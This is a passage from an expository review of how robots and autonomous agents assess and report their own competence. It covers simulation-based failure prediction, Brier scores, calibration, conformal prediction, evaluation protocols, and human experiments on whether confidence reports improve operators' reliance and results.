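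Suppose the truck has to load, cross a bridge and unload, with success rates of 0.99, 0.85 and 0.95 and average times of 5, 20 and 5 minutes. Its chance of success is about 0.80 and a complete run takes 30 minutes on average. It fails at the bridge with probability 0.99 × 0.15, or about 0.15, compared with 0.01 while loading and 0.04 while unloading. The dispatcher therefore learns that the bridge is the main risk.

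For longer tasks, the robot simulates the sequence:

1. It checks whether the next action's preconditions hold in the simulated world. If they don't, the run fails there.
2. It draws a duration and an outcome at random from the recorded distributions.
3. If the action succeeds, it updates the simulated world and moves on to the next action.
4. After many runs, it reports the share that succeeded, the typical duration, and the action at which most failures occurred.

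Frasca and Scheutz argue that simulation can also trace the delayed effects of a failure. In their example, a tray of parts slips from the robot's gripper, but the robot can still drive to the next table, so the failure only appears when it tries to put the tray down. However, their printed algorithm ends a run as soon as an action misses its success conditions, so it would place this failure at the pick-up. The difference matters because a user who is told that the put-down is the likely point of failure may clear the table when the robot needs a better grip.

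They tested the method on a mobile robot with an arm, which gathered gearbox parts in a crowded 3-by-3-metre arena. To build its records, the robot attempted to fetch each part 25 times and to assemble the full set 25 times. It then simulated each test task 15 times and carried it out 15 times. For fetching a large gear, it accurately predicted the chance of success and correctly identified picking up the gear as the most likely failure. Its predictions for assembly were less accurate, because it unexpectedly failed to deliver the finished tray when its motion planner could not find a way to grasp it. The predicted times for assembly were also much further from the actual ones, with a divergence of 4.9 compared with 0.3 for fetching, where 0 means identical distributions. Fifteen attempts are few for judging accuracy, since they can estimate a success rate near 50 per cent only to within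 about 25 percentage points either way.

### What the robot computes and what the person understands

When a dispatcher makes a bad decision after reading a report, the fault may lie in the assessment, the message or her interpretation. Norton and colleagues propose separate metrics for each. They also add a stage in which the robot observes the person's response and may try again to communicate. For example, a robot that expects to drop a bin warns that it is unlikely to succeed, the person asks why, and the robot gives more detail.

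Suppose the truck calculates an 80 per cent chance of delivery by nine o'clock. If it arrives on time on only half of such runs, the assessment is wrong, and comparing predicted with actual arrival times will reveal the error. If the forecast is right but the screen shows only "good confidence", the message omits the deadline. Norton and colleagues would examine how abstract the message is and which kinds of information it includes. If the message is complete but the dispatcher thinks nine o'clock is the departure time, only testing her understanding will reveal the mistake.

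One account divides understanding into perceiving the message, grasping its meaning and using it to anticipate what will happen. To test perception, a researcher can ask the person to repeat the message, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control. Follow-up questions can indicate where the meaning was unclear. To test anticipation, the researcher can pause the task and ask what the robot will do next. A person may understand every word and still fail this test, for instance by turning a screw upright to help the robot even though the screw is too big for its gripper.

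Norton and colleagues also distinguish how accurate a person's expectations are from how easily she forms them. A vague but reassuring report could leave the dispatcher confident and wrong, so asking her whether it was clear isn't enough to evaluate it.

Some of the metrics for messages also need careful interpretation. "Comprehensiveness" is the number of kinds of information in a message divided by the number the robot can communicate. A robot that can state only a probability would score 100 per cent every time, while one that included three of six possible kinds would score 50 per cent. Norton and colleagues describe their metrics as a starting point and acknowledge that some still lack robust experimental validation.

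### Rewriting "good confidence"

The 2022 study used reports such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". This names the task but omits the standard, the chance of success, the conditions and the evidence. Norton and colleagues' definition of proficiency covers most of what is missing: how likely the robot is to accomplish the task, within what time, under what variations in its environment, and by what standard. For the truck's fast route, a better report would be:

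> In about 80 of every 100 runs like this one, the full load reaches the harbour shop by nine o'clock. The gang steals the load on the other 20. These figures come from 1,000 simulated runs and assume that the gang still uses the same roads as last month. There have been no real deliveries on this route yet.

A dispatcher who accepts at most one theft in ten can now refuse the run. The old report would have rated confidence as "good" or "very good", depending on the year's boundaries. If she has heard that the gang has moved, she also knows not to rely on the figure. The rounded "about 80" suits the evidence because the sampling error with 1,000 runs is two or three percentage points. The larger doubt is whether the model of the gang is right, and the report states that separately.

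The longer report takes more time to read, which matters little before departure but more during the run. A supervisor with several trucks to watch mainly needs to know what has changed. An alert could be "Now expected ten minutes late because mud has halved the truck's speed", with the full report available on request.

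## Checking whether the self-assessment is accurate

The rewritten report gives the fast route about an 80 in 100 chance of a safe, punctual delivery. That figure comes from the truck's own simulations, so it may be wrong however clearly the report is written. Israelsen and colleagues compare an overconfident machine to a person showing the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate it. FaMSeC's factors and its external standard give some protection against this. But the software computes the factors largely from the truck's own version of the task, so an error in that version can affect both the forecast and the checks.

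An evaluator has to compare the machine's self-assessments with its results. Before each run, she records the machine's forecast of its chance of success and the standard that counts as success. Afterwards, she records a 1 if the run met the standard and a 0 if it didn't. A single failure doesn't refute a forecast of 80 per cent, which allows for 20 failures in 100 runs, so she needs many runs and a way to summarise them.

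### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and results. For $n$ runs with forecasts $p_i$ and results $y_i$,

$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

It ranges from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Suppose the truck forecasts 0.9 before each of ten runs. If nine succeed, the score is

$$\frac{9 \times 0.1^2 + 1 \times 0.9^2}{10} = 0.09,$$

and if only five succeed, it is 0.41. A truck that always forecast 0.5 would score 0.25 whatever happened, so any score above 0.25 is worse than a permanent "don't know".

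The expected score is lowest, and so best, when the truck forecasts its true chance of success. If that chance is $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score for one run is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term depends only on the task, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. A truck with a true chance of 0.9 therefore has an expected score of 0.09 if it forecasts 0.9 and 0.10 if it forecasts 1.

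Because of the second term, even perfect forecasts rarely score zero. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, therefore warns against comparing scores from different sets of cases. Perfect forecasts score 0.25 on runs with a 50% chance of success. A truck that forecasts 0.8 on easy roads, where the true chance is 0.98, gets a better score of about 0.05, although its forecasts are much worse than the perfect ones.

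### Calibration without discrimination

A system can be well calibrated and still give the dispatcher nothing to choose by. Suppose the truck makes 80 deliveries by day, of which 78 succeed, and 20 by night, of which 12 succeed. Its overall success rate is 90 per cent. Here are three ways it could report its confidence:

| Reports | By day | By night | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
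| Always the average | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.090 |
| The rate for each time of day | 0.975 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.068 |
| Far too cautious | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.298 |

Discrimination again runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfectly separating successes from failures, with tied forecasts counting half. The truck that always reports its average gives the correct overall success rate, but a dispatcher who reads "90 per cent" every evening cannot tell that she should refuse the night run. The over-cautious truck ranks the runs as well as the best truck does, but its numbers would lead her to cancel deliveries that nearly always succeed.

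*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) points out that measures based only on ranking ignore calibration, whereas the Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration and can be split into a part for each. In the table, unavoidable uncertainty contributes 0.09 to the score. Telling day from night subtracts 0.0225, and the cautious truck's miscalibration adds 0.23. The most useful truck improves on the uninformative one by only 0.0225, so an evaluator should report the parts as well as the total.

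Always forecasting the average success rate $\bar{y}$ gives a score of $\bar{y} - \bar{y}^2$, which is a natural baseline. Hoessly cautions that a score near this baseline doesn't prove that the forecasts are worthless, since all the runs may have had about the same chance of success.

### Outcome scores that are not probabilities

The Brier score requires a probability, and FaMSeC's outcome score is a probability only when a run has two possible results. When a run has more than two, the outcome score also depends on the margins, so it doesn't predict how often any event will occur.

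For example, the truck's fast route meets a 500-point standard 80 per cent of the time, but its outcome score is −0.65, or 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the truck's model is perfect, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected Brier score of 0.16. An evaluator who entered 0.17 as the forecast would get an expected Brier score of 0.55 and wrongly conclude that the model was terrible.

She should instead score the predicted frequency of acceptable runs, which the software can count from the same simulations. With ranked outcomes, she can do this at every boundary between classes, such as "delivered at all" and "delivered on time". To check the partial moments, she can compare the average predicted margins above and below the standard with the average margins in real runs. Israelsen and colleagues describe the Brier score as a test for outcome assessment in general, but without adjustment it works only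 for outcomes with two values.

### DARPA's four requirements

Accurate probabilities are only part of what a sponsor might demand. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, funded much of the work on this problem. When DARPA (2019) announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme, it gave as a reason that autonomous systems could not tell their operators when weather or lighting had changed their competence. The programme is now complete, according to DARPA's *CAML* page. By Israelsen and colleagues' account, it asked research teams for ways to measure four things:

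- Coverage: does the assessment include every influence on competence? For the truck, these might be the gang, the weather and the load.
- Correctness: is the effect of each influence right? Rain may slow the truck without making theft more likely.
- Fidelity: are the predicted levels of competence accurate? The Brier score belongs here.
- Reliability: does the system keep to the level of competence it has stated?

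The teams had to devise their own numerical measures for these questions, and the results need careful reading. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a system from the defence company BAE Systems that assessed a neural network for a simulated self-driving car. The network judged the distance to obstacles from camera images, and the team generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night.

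They report coverage above 95 per cent. A team can calculate coverage only against a list of known influences, so the figure leaves out any that nobody thought of. To measure correctness, they counted how often the system predicted the network's "strategy", meaning which group of similar internal activation patterns an image would produce. The system was right 90 per cent of the time when it had to name one strategy, and 100 per cent when it could give a distribution over several. Predicting the strategy is narrower than knowing the effect of each influence.

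Fidelity was 80 per cent with a coarse summary of the conditions and 99 per cent with the full description. Planer and Sierchio say they used the Brier score, but a raw Brier score gets lower as forecasts improve, so they must have converted it somehow. For reliability, they give only an example requirement, that in sunshine the network should detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time to avoid them.

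### Forecasts from learned world models

The delivery truck's designers wrote its world model by hand. A robot can also learn one from recordings of its own movements, but errors in the learned model then become a main source of wrong forecasts. Acharya and colleagues tested this in their 2022 work on deep generative models. Their world model was a recurrent variational autoencoder, a neural network with memory that generates many different but plausible futures. It forecast the whole run from the starting state alone. They trained it on random actions so that it would work with any policy.

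They compared it with two simpler networks. One had no memory and predicted a bell curve for each next step. The other was deterministic and produced a single future, so it could forecast only success or failure. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. Pusher is the arm-and-ball task mentioned earlier. The researchers added random noise to the actions, of up to 20 per cent of the allowed range, or varied the arm's strength between 50 and 100 per cent without giving the model that information. The Brier scores come from 1,000 forecasts in each environment:

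| Condition | Generative model | Bell-curve network | Deterministic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, noise | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, noise | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The generative model had the best score in every row, and its calibration curve, which plots forecast against observed frequencies, was the closest to correct. The table doesn't include success rates, so it doesn't show how well any of the models did compared with a constant forecast. For example, the generative model's average for Pusher was 0.088, but if the arm succeeded in 90 per cent of runs, a constant forecast of 0.9 would have scored 0.09. The 0.060 in the last row also doesn't show that hidden arm strength made forecasting easier, since those runs may have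 had more predictable results.

This model captured only randomness in the environment, which researchers call aleatoric uncertainty. A learned model also has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from its own limited training and shrinks with more data. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Competency Assessment of Autonomous Agents*, separated the two by training several generative models on the same task. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a forecast is, then

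$$\text{model uncertainty} = H(\text{average forecast}) - \text{average } H(\text{each forecast}).$$

If every model gives the truck a 50 per cent chance of success, the models agree and the uncertainty lies in the task. But if half the models are certain of success and half of failure, the average is still 50 per cent, and all the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the models. More data would help only in the second case.

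For Pusher, with 30 seconds to reach the target, the results were:

| Condition | Environmental randomness, bits | Model uncertainty, bits | Forecast chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.129 | 0.376 | 99.6% |
| Noise | 0.286 | 0.508 | 75.2% |
| States outside the training range | 0.153 | 0.690 | 84.3% |

Each kind of uncertainty was highest where it should be. But the forecast for unfamiliar states was 84.3 per cent, higher than for the noisy task, even though the models had learned least about those states. The paper gives no actual success rates for comparison, so the 84.3 per cent could be accurate or badly overconfident. A user who saw only the percentage would have no warning that it might be too high.

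Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is also difficult because a model trained on little data makes errors that look like randomness. A generative model can learn to reproduce these errors, which counts the same uncertainty twice. To address this, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2023), in *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories*, trained several ordinary forecasting networks, subtracted a randomly chosen network's forecast from the actual outcome, and trained the generative model on the difference. They then added the generative model's output to the ordinary forecast.

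They tested this "residual" model on Pusher with noise and on a simulated drone whose payload weight varied but was not given to the model. Each test had 250 scenarios, and the question in each was whether the ball or the drone would reach its target in time. They also repeated the training with less data, using a tenth as much for Pusher.

| Brier score | Residual model | 2022 generative design | Bell-curve network |
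|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, ample data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
| Pusher, little data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Drone, ample data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Drone, little data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The residual model scored best throughout, with a wide margin on Pusher. But when it had little data on the drone, it barely beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering "don't know". The bell-curve network's forecasts for the drone were so confidently wrong that reversing each one would have improved its score.

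The most sobering result is in the middle column, where the design that had scored 0.119 on noisy Pusher in 2022 scored 0.391 on a version with a different success criterion and a different set of runs. A good validation result on one task seems to be weak evidence of accuracy on the next, even with the same robot arm. Some newer systems skip the simulation. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains a world model to predict the agent's competence directly, and its predictions need the same checks on each new task.

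### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

If forecasts are too high, an evaluator can correct them with data from past runs. Conformal prediction does this with a mathematical guarantee and without assuming that results follow a bell curve. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) applies it to the chance that an agent's total reward will land in a range chosen by the user. The agent warns the user if that chance drops below an agreed level, such as 99 per cent.

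The method works as follows, with delivery time in place of reward:

1. Train a model to predict the whole distribution of delivery times from the truck's current state.
2. Take $n$ further runs that the model has never seen, and find the percentile of the predicted distribution at which each actual time fell.
3. For a new run, find the percentile at which the model places the deadline.
4. Count how many of the $n$ runs fell below that percentile, divide by $n+1$, and add $1/(2n+2)$.

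Suppose the model gives a 90 per cent chance of arriving within 30 minutes, so the deadline is at the 90th percentile of its predicted arrival times. If the model were right, about 89 of 99 past runs would have finished below the 90th percentile it predicted for each of them, but only 74 did. The corrected chance is 74/100 + 1/200, or about 75 per cent.

The corrected percentiles are guaranteed to be right on average, to within $1/(2n+2)$, for any finite number of runs and however poor the original model is. Because the average is over all possible sets of past and future runs, the guarantee does not cover night deliveries in particular or one dispatcher's chosen deadline. The forecasts could still be too high at night and too low by day.

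It also assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past runs and the new one is equally likely. If the gang moves to a new district, the next run won't resemble the past ones, and the guarantee no longer holds. Successive moments within a run aren't exchangeable either, so Guyer and Dietterich treat each complete run as one data point and make a separate correction for each time step. *Distributional Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes* (2026) extends the approach to sequences in which each value depends on earlier ones, but it still assumes that the pattern of dependence stays the same over time, so it would not cover the gang's move.

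Guyer and Dietterich tested their method on a small StarCraft 2 battle and on a simulated river network where an agent tries to control tamarisk, an invasive tree. Ranges meant to contain 80 per cent of total rewards contained 80.3 per cent in StarCraft and 79.9 per cent in the river task. The forecasts for a fixed target range had average calibration errors of only 0.013 and 0.004.

Those errors are less impressive than they look. The researchers chose the target range to contain the middle 80 per cent of results, so a constant forecast of 80 per cent would have had a calibration error of zero. Better evidence is that many of the forecasts moved to nearly 0 or 1 before the run ended, which a constant forecast cannot do. The researchers didn't compare the method with the uncorrected model, so the experiments don't show how much the correction contributed. Because the guarantee holds for one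 time step at a time, it doesn't limit false alarms for a supervisor who watches the figure throughout the run.

### When accurate forecasts still lead to bad choices

A world model can pass these tests and still mislead a planner. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small prediction error can reverse the choice between two nearly equal actions, and that a huge error about something irrelevant may change nothing. It also proves that records of ordinary operation cannot always show whether a bad result came from the world model or from the way the agent makes decisions. For example, if the truck always takes the bridge and often loses its load, its records don't show what would have happened on the ferry.

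Their remedy is to test the comparison that the decision depends on. The agent departs from its usual behaviour only if the predicted advantage is larger than a bound on the prediction error. The researchers calibrate this bound on earlier comparisons. If the ferry looks 60 points better than the bridge but the bound is 80, the truck keeps to the bridge until someone has gathered more evidence.

On three benchmarks of software tool use, agents built on the language model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time on their own. Always following the world model lowered that to 50.8 per cent, while using this rule raised it to 91.6 per cent. The calibrated version of the bound also assumes exchangeability, so it needs new evidence when conditions change.

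### A test protocol

For the delivery truck, an evaluator could put these lessons together like this:

1. Fix the standard, the software and the conditions before the first run, and store every forecast before its result is known.
2. Keep separate data for training, correction and testing. Guyer and Dietterich divided 10,000 runs into 2,500, 2,500 and 5,000. For the truck, the test set should consist of whole road networks that it has never seen, because runs on one network resemble each other.
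3. Change the conditions, with noisier steering, a hidden change in load, unfamiliar roads and a gang with new habits. Report each condition separately, since overconfidence in one can cancel underconfidence in another.
4. Carry out runs whatever the forecast, in simulation or on a closed course if necessary. If dispatchers cancel every run with a low forecast, nobody learns whether those forecasts were right. A run that a supervisor rescues doesn't count as the truck's success.
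5. Report the Brier score beside that of a constant forecast on the same runs, together with discrimination, a calibration curve, and the gap between the average forecast and the success rate.

The number of runs needed depends on how small a difference matters. Where the truck forecasts 80 per cent, 100 runs can estimate the true rate to within about 8 percentage points either way, and 400 runs to within about 4. Each point on a calibration curve needs its own set of runs, so ten points at the finer precision take about 4,000 runs.

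The Brier score alone can miss large errors in small samples. In one of Hoessly's simulations, with 300 cases, perfect forecasts of a fairly rare event usually scored between 0.037 and 0.074. Forecasts that were 10 percentage points too high usually scored between 0.050 and 0.080, so the ranges mostly overlapped. Comparing the average forecast with the observed rate would have easily revealed the error, because chance alone would rarely move the gap between them by more than 3 points.

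Rare failures need separate treatment. Suppose the truck's forecast is one theft in 1,000 runs, but the true rate is one in 100. This tenfold error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1 per cent. It raises expected log loss, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, by about 25 per cent. Log loss becomes infinite if a run fails after a forecast of certain success. The simplest check is to compare the 10 thefts forecast over 10,000 runs with the roughly 100 the evaluator would see.

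A designer who sees no failures needs about 3,000 runs to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Conformal methods also need many runs, since an interval that allows one miss in 1,000 requires at least 999 for the correction. A designer who can't do that many runs can provoke failures in simulation by starting the gang close to the truck, then weight the results by how often such starts occur in service. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on the simulator and those weights.

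## Testing whether reports improve reliance

An accurate forecast can still fail to help the dispatcher. She may ignore it, misread it, or follow it so closely that she stops using what she knows about the roads. Researchers can find out whether a report helps only by watching people make decisions with and without it.

Experiments can test whether reports improve reliance, joint performance, or both. Reliance improves if people delegate more of the tasks that the machine can do and fewer of those it can't. Joint performance improves if the person and the machine together get better results, such as more deliveries or fewer crashes. Some experiments have found better reliance without better joint performance.

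### Approving deliveries

Israelsen tested competence reports on the delivery problem for his 2019 doctoral dissertation. According to a later summary by Israelsen and colleagues, 255 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, acted as dispatchers. They looked at randomly generated road maps and authorised or cancelled each run. The destination and the starting points of the truck and the gang varied between maps. One group saw an outcome assessment in words, another saw a solver quality report, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. The same tree-search planner drove the truck in all four groups.

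Participants earned money for approved runs that succeeded. They lost a lot if the gang caught a truck they had approved, and a little each time they cancelled. If a delivery earns $R$, a theft costs $H$ and a cancellation costs $L$, approving a run pays better than cancelling it when the chance of success exceeds

$$\frac{H-L}{R+H}.$$

With made-up values of 1, 4 and 0.5, the threshold is 70 per cent. The payments therefore rewarded people for telling good runs from bad ones, the judgement the reports are meant to support.

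The group with both reports performed significantly better than the other groups and expressed slightly more trust in the planner. Israelsen and colleagues take the small rise in trust as a good sign. The deliveries were difficult, so a large rise would have suggested that the mere presence of the reports impressed people.

Their summary describes better performance as completing more deliveries on average, which is a weak measure by itself. If every group saw the same number of runs, a dispatcher could complete the most deliveries by approving every run, including those that end in theft. The number of thefts or the total earned would show whether the reports improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to approve runs.

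The two single-report groups also saw a report, so simply having one can't explain why the group with both did better. The result also fits the earlier argument that an outcome score is hard to interpret without knowing how good the planner is. However, two reports may attract more attention than one, and the summary includes no group that saw two meaningless reports.

The choice of maps may have limited the benefit of the reports. The researchers left out densely connected road networks, so participants could partly judge the danger by eye. Reports might help more on maps that people can't judge at a glance.

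### Driving between the craters

In the navigation study by Conlon and colleagues (2022), 155 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each guided a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. They could switch between automatic and manual control at any time, or abort the task. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Driving into a crater ended the task in either mode. Debris knocked the robot into a neighbouring square, but only under automatic control, so people had a good reason to take over.

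The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of two kinds of report and one of two kinds of driving:

- An informed report gave the label calculated by outcome assessment, while a random report gave any of the five labels with equal probability.
- A robot with good driving followed its planned policy, while an erratic one followed it half the time and otherwise moved at random.

Participants did not know which kinds they had. Everyone also completed a set of tasks without reports, and the order of the sets varied.

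Participants started each task with 5 points, which the researchers later converted into a bonus. They lost 5 points if the robot hit a crater, 3 if they aborted, and 0.1 for each manual move. Driving 30 squares by hand therefore left them with 2 points, the same as aborting. If they left the robot alone, they kept all 5 points if it arrived and none if it failed, so on average they kept more points than with either alternative if the robot's chance of success was above 40 per cent. The best strategy was often to take over for a few moves near the debris and then hand back control.

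To measure reliance, Conlon and colleagues used the "control proportion":

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}},$$

where $a$ is the number of moves each one made. The measure is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the person did. If the robot made 24 moves and the person made 6, it is 18/30, or 0.6.

Participants did more of the driving when the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than when it reported "good" or "very good" confidence. Conlon and colleagues point out that participants tended to do this whether or not the reports were accurate. This was not necessarily careless, because participants had read that the labels expressed the robot's own assessment, and they had little chance in four tasks to discover that random reports were worthless. Even with the worst reports, they used automatic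 control for some of the driving.

Teams with informed reports had fewer failures than teams without reports, and their participants aborted more tasks. Stated trust hardly changed. The quality of the robot's driving mattered much more than the reports, with a moderate effect on failures and a large effect on trust.

The control proportion measures how much of the driving the person did, but not whether she drove at the right times. Someone who drives ten moves through a patch of debris and leaves the other 20 to the robot scores 0.33, the same as someone who drives the ten easiest squares and hands over at the debris. An erratic robot also makes extra moves, which change the score even if the person's behaviour stays the same. A researcher could correct for this by simulating each task to find which squares the person should have driven, then counting how often she drove them.

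### Rechecking the statistics

Conlon and colleagues compared outcomes with a chi-square test, which measures how much the mix of successes, aborted tasks and failures differs between conditions. They reported the effect size as Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). With two conditions, V is $\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks.

| Comparison | Tasks | Chi-square | Printed effect size | Recalculated |
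|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good and erratic driving | 1,237 | 164.02 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Informed reports and none | 904 | 19.81 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The effect of the reports is therefore about a third smaller than the paper states. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.15 is small, but the paper calls the effect moderate.

The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight. Someone who drives carefully on one task probably drives carefully on the others, so eight results from one person provide less information than one result from each of eight people. A rough correction divides the chi-square by

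$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks per person in each condition and $\rho$ is the correlation between one person's results. The 904 tasks fit 155 people doing four tasks without reports and 71 of them doing another four with informed reports, so $m$ is 4. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the statistic falls to 12.4 and the p-value rises from below 0.0001 to about 0.002. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the p-value is about 0.02.

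The difference between informed reports and none would therefore probably remain significant in a proper analysis. The correction may even be too strict, because the people with informed reports also did tasks without them, and comparing each person's results with and without reports would remove much of the variation between people. The effect of good driving would remain significant (p < 0.0001) even if each person's eight results were always identical.

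The trust ratings have a similar problem. Participants rated their trust after each set of four tasks, which gives about 310 ratings per scale. But one comparison is printed with 1,149.7 degrees of freedom, which requires more than 1,150 observations, so the analysis must have counted each rating several times, perhaps once for every task in the set. This repetition makes differences look more certain than they are, yet the reports still had no significant effect on trust. The printed statistics imply that informed reports raised ratings of the robot's capability by about 0.11 standard deviations and of its reliability by about 0.05. Good driving raised both by at least one standard deviation. The paper's abstract mentions "small increases in self-reported trust". The averages did rise, but the increases could easily be due to chance.

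A significant chi-square test on three outcomes shows that the mix of outcomes changed, but not necessarily that failures fell. Part of the change was a rise in aborted tasks. A participant gains 2 points when an aborted task replaces a failure, but loses 3 when it replaces an effortless success. Whether the teams did better overall depends on how often each of these happened. The total bonus would have shown this, but Conlon and colleagues analysed the outcomes instead.

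The informed reports may also have been wrong for half the robots. According to the paper, the software calculated each label by simulating the planned policy 100 times, but an erratic robot departed from that policy half the time. Unless the simulations included the random moves, a "good" report from an erratic robot was overconfident. Analyzing only the robots that drove well would be a fairer test of accurate reports.

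The most important gap is that the test on outcomes left out the random reports, which the researchers had included to imitate a robot that assesses itself badly. The test compared informed reports only with no reports, so the published result can't separate the value of the information from the effect of seeing any warning at all.

### A second paper and a demonstration

Later that year, the same researchers published a fuller account, *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), at a robotics conference. The study again had an operator guide a robot in an online navigation task. Israelsen and colleagues write that it compared FaMSeC reports with randomly generated ones and found benefits similar to those in the delivery study. Conlon and colleagues (2024) also say it found better decisions and performance, and more trust.

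The two navigation papers have similar author lists, dates, tasks and methods, and the first presents only some of its results, so they may draw on the same participants. They should be counted as one experiment unless their data prove to be separate.

Israelsen and colleagues also list the 2024 work with a physical robot among the controlled studies with human participants, and describe its findings as similar. The 2024 paper contradicts this. In it, Conlon and colleagues call their ten live runs, supervised by the first author, a "proof-of-concept demonstration" and leave full studies with human participants to future work. There was no condition without reports. The supervisor also knew how the system worked and could have seen on video from the robot's camera that a box was in the way.

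The direct evidence that FaMSeC reports improve decisions comes from one delivery study and one or two navigation studies. All used simulated robots, short tasks and online participants, who lost a small bonus if they misjudged the robot. None tested supervisors who relied on the same machine for weeks.

### Confidence displays in cockpits and on robots

Research on other confidence displays fills some of these gaps. McGuirl and Sarter's 2006 experiment with the confidence trend display tested experts on a realistic task. Thirty flight instructors each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, during which ice could build up on the wings or the tail. The right response depends on where the ice is, and the wrong one can make the problem worse. A decision aid based on a neural network helped the pilots diagnose it. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw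 its confidence continually updated.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. Their reliance on the aid also improved, as they were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

Both groups had information about the aid's reliability, so the advantage came from information about the particular encounter, or possibly from a changing display attracting more attention. An equivalent test for the truck would give one group of dispatchers the truck's average success rate and another group a forecast for each run.

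*Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) studied people who shared control with a remote robot. The robot became unreliable at planned moments, and the researchers repeatedly asked participants about their trust during each run. Feedback about the robot's confidence changed how people divided control, independently of their trust. This agrees with the navigation study, in which people adjusted control according to the reports but their trust ratings barely changed.

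Their experiment also showed that a questionnaire given at the end of a run can miss a loss of trust during it, as happened when the robot failed early. Conlon and colleagues asked about trust only after each set of four tasks, so they could have missed such changes. In a companion paper, *Robot Confidence and Trust Alignment* (2013), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues reported that confidence feedback helped keep people's trust in line with the robot's performance from moment to moment.

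What people see a machine do can also influence them more than its report. Rechkemmer and Yin showed people a machine learning model's confidence in individual predictions together with its accuracy. This confidence changed people's beliefs about the model's accuracy, but its stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether they followed its predictions and how much they said they trusted it. The large effect of good driving on trust in the navigation study fits this pattern. A dispatcher who has watched three trucks in a row lose their cargo may refuse the fourth run whatever its report says, even if that run is easy.

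A confidence display can also change how people see their own abilities. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and that the shift could persist after the AI was gone. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right reduced the effect. An operator decides whether to take over partly by comparing the robot's abilities with her own. If a confident report also makes her more confident in herself, the comparison may change less than the designer expects. Experiments on competence reports could check this by asking participants, before and after each report, how well they expect to do the task by hand.

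### Better reliance without better results

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found a clear case in which reliance improved but performance did not. Participants used census data to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They made a first guess, then received help from an AI model and gave a final answer. In some conditions they could not see the model's prediction and had to decide whether to let it answer for them, which is closer to delegating a delivery.

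Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when its confidence was high and less when it was low, which is the purpose of a confidence display. But their final answers were no more accurate than those of people who didn't see the confidence. According to the researchers, the same cases were difficult for both people and the model, so a person who rejected a doubtful prediction had no better answer to replace it with.

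A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that 80 per cent of tasks are easy and 20 per cent are hard. The machine succeeds on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 60 per cent of the hard ones, and the person on 85 and 60 per cent. Leaving everything to the machine gives

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.88.$$

If a perfect report led the person to take over every hard task, the total would also be 0.88, because she does no better than the machine on those tasks. If she succeeded on 80 per cent of them, the total would rise to 0.92. Improving the report can't raise the largest possible gain, which depends on how often the person is better than the machine and by how much.

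The navigation study gave people this advantage by design, because debris had no effect under manual control. A real operator driving a robot through a delayed video link might be worse at crossing debris than the robot's software. The same accurate report of low confidence could then lead her to take over and make the result worse.

The truck's dispatcher, by contrast, can only approve or cancel a run. She needs no driving skill to benefit from canceling one that will probably fail. How much she benefits depends on how much a theft costs compared with a missed delivery, and on how many bad runs she would have approved without the report.

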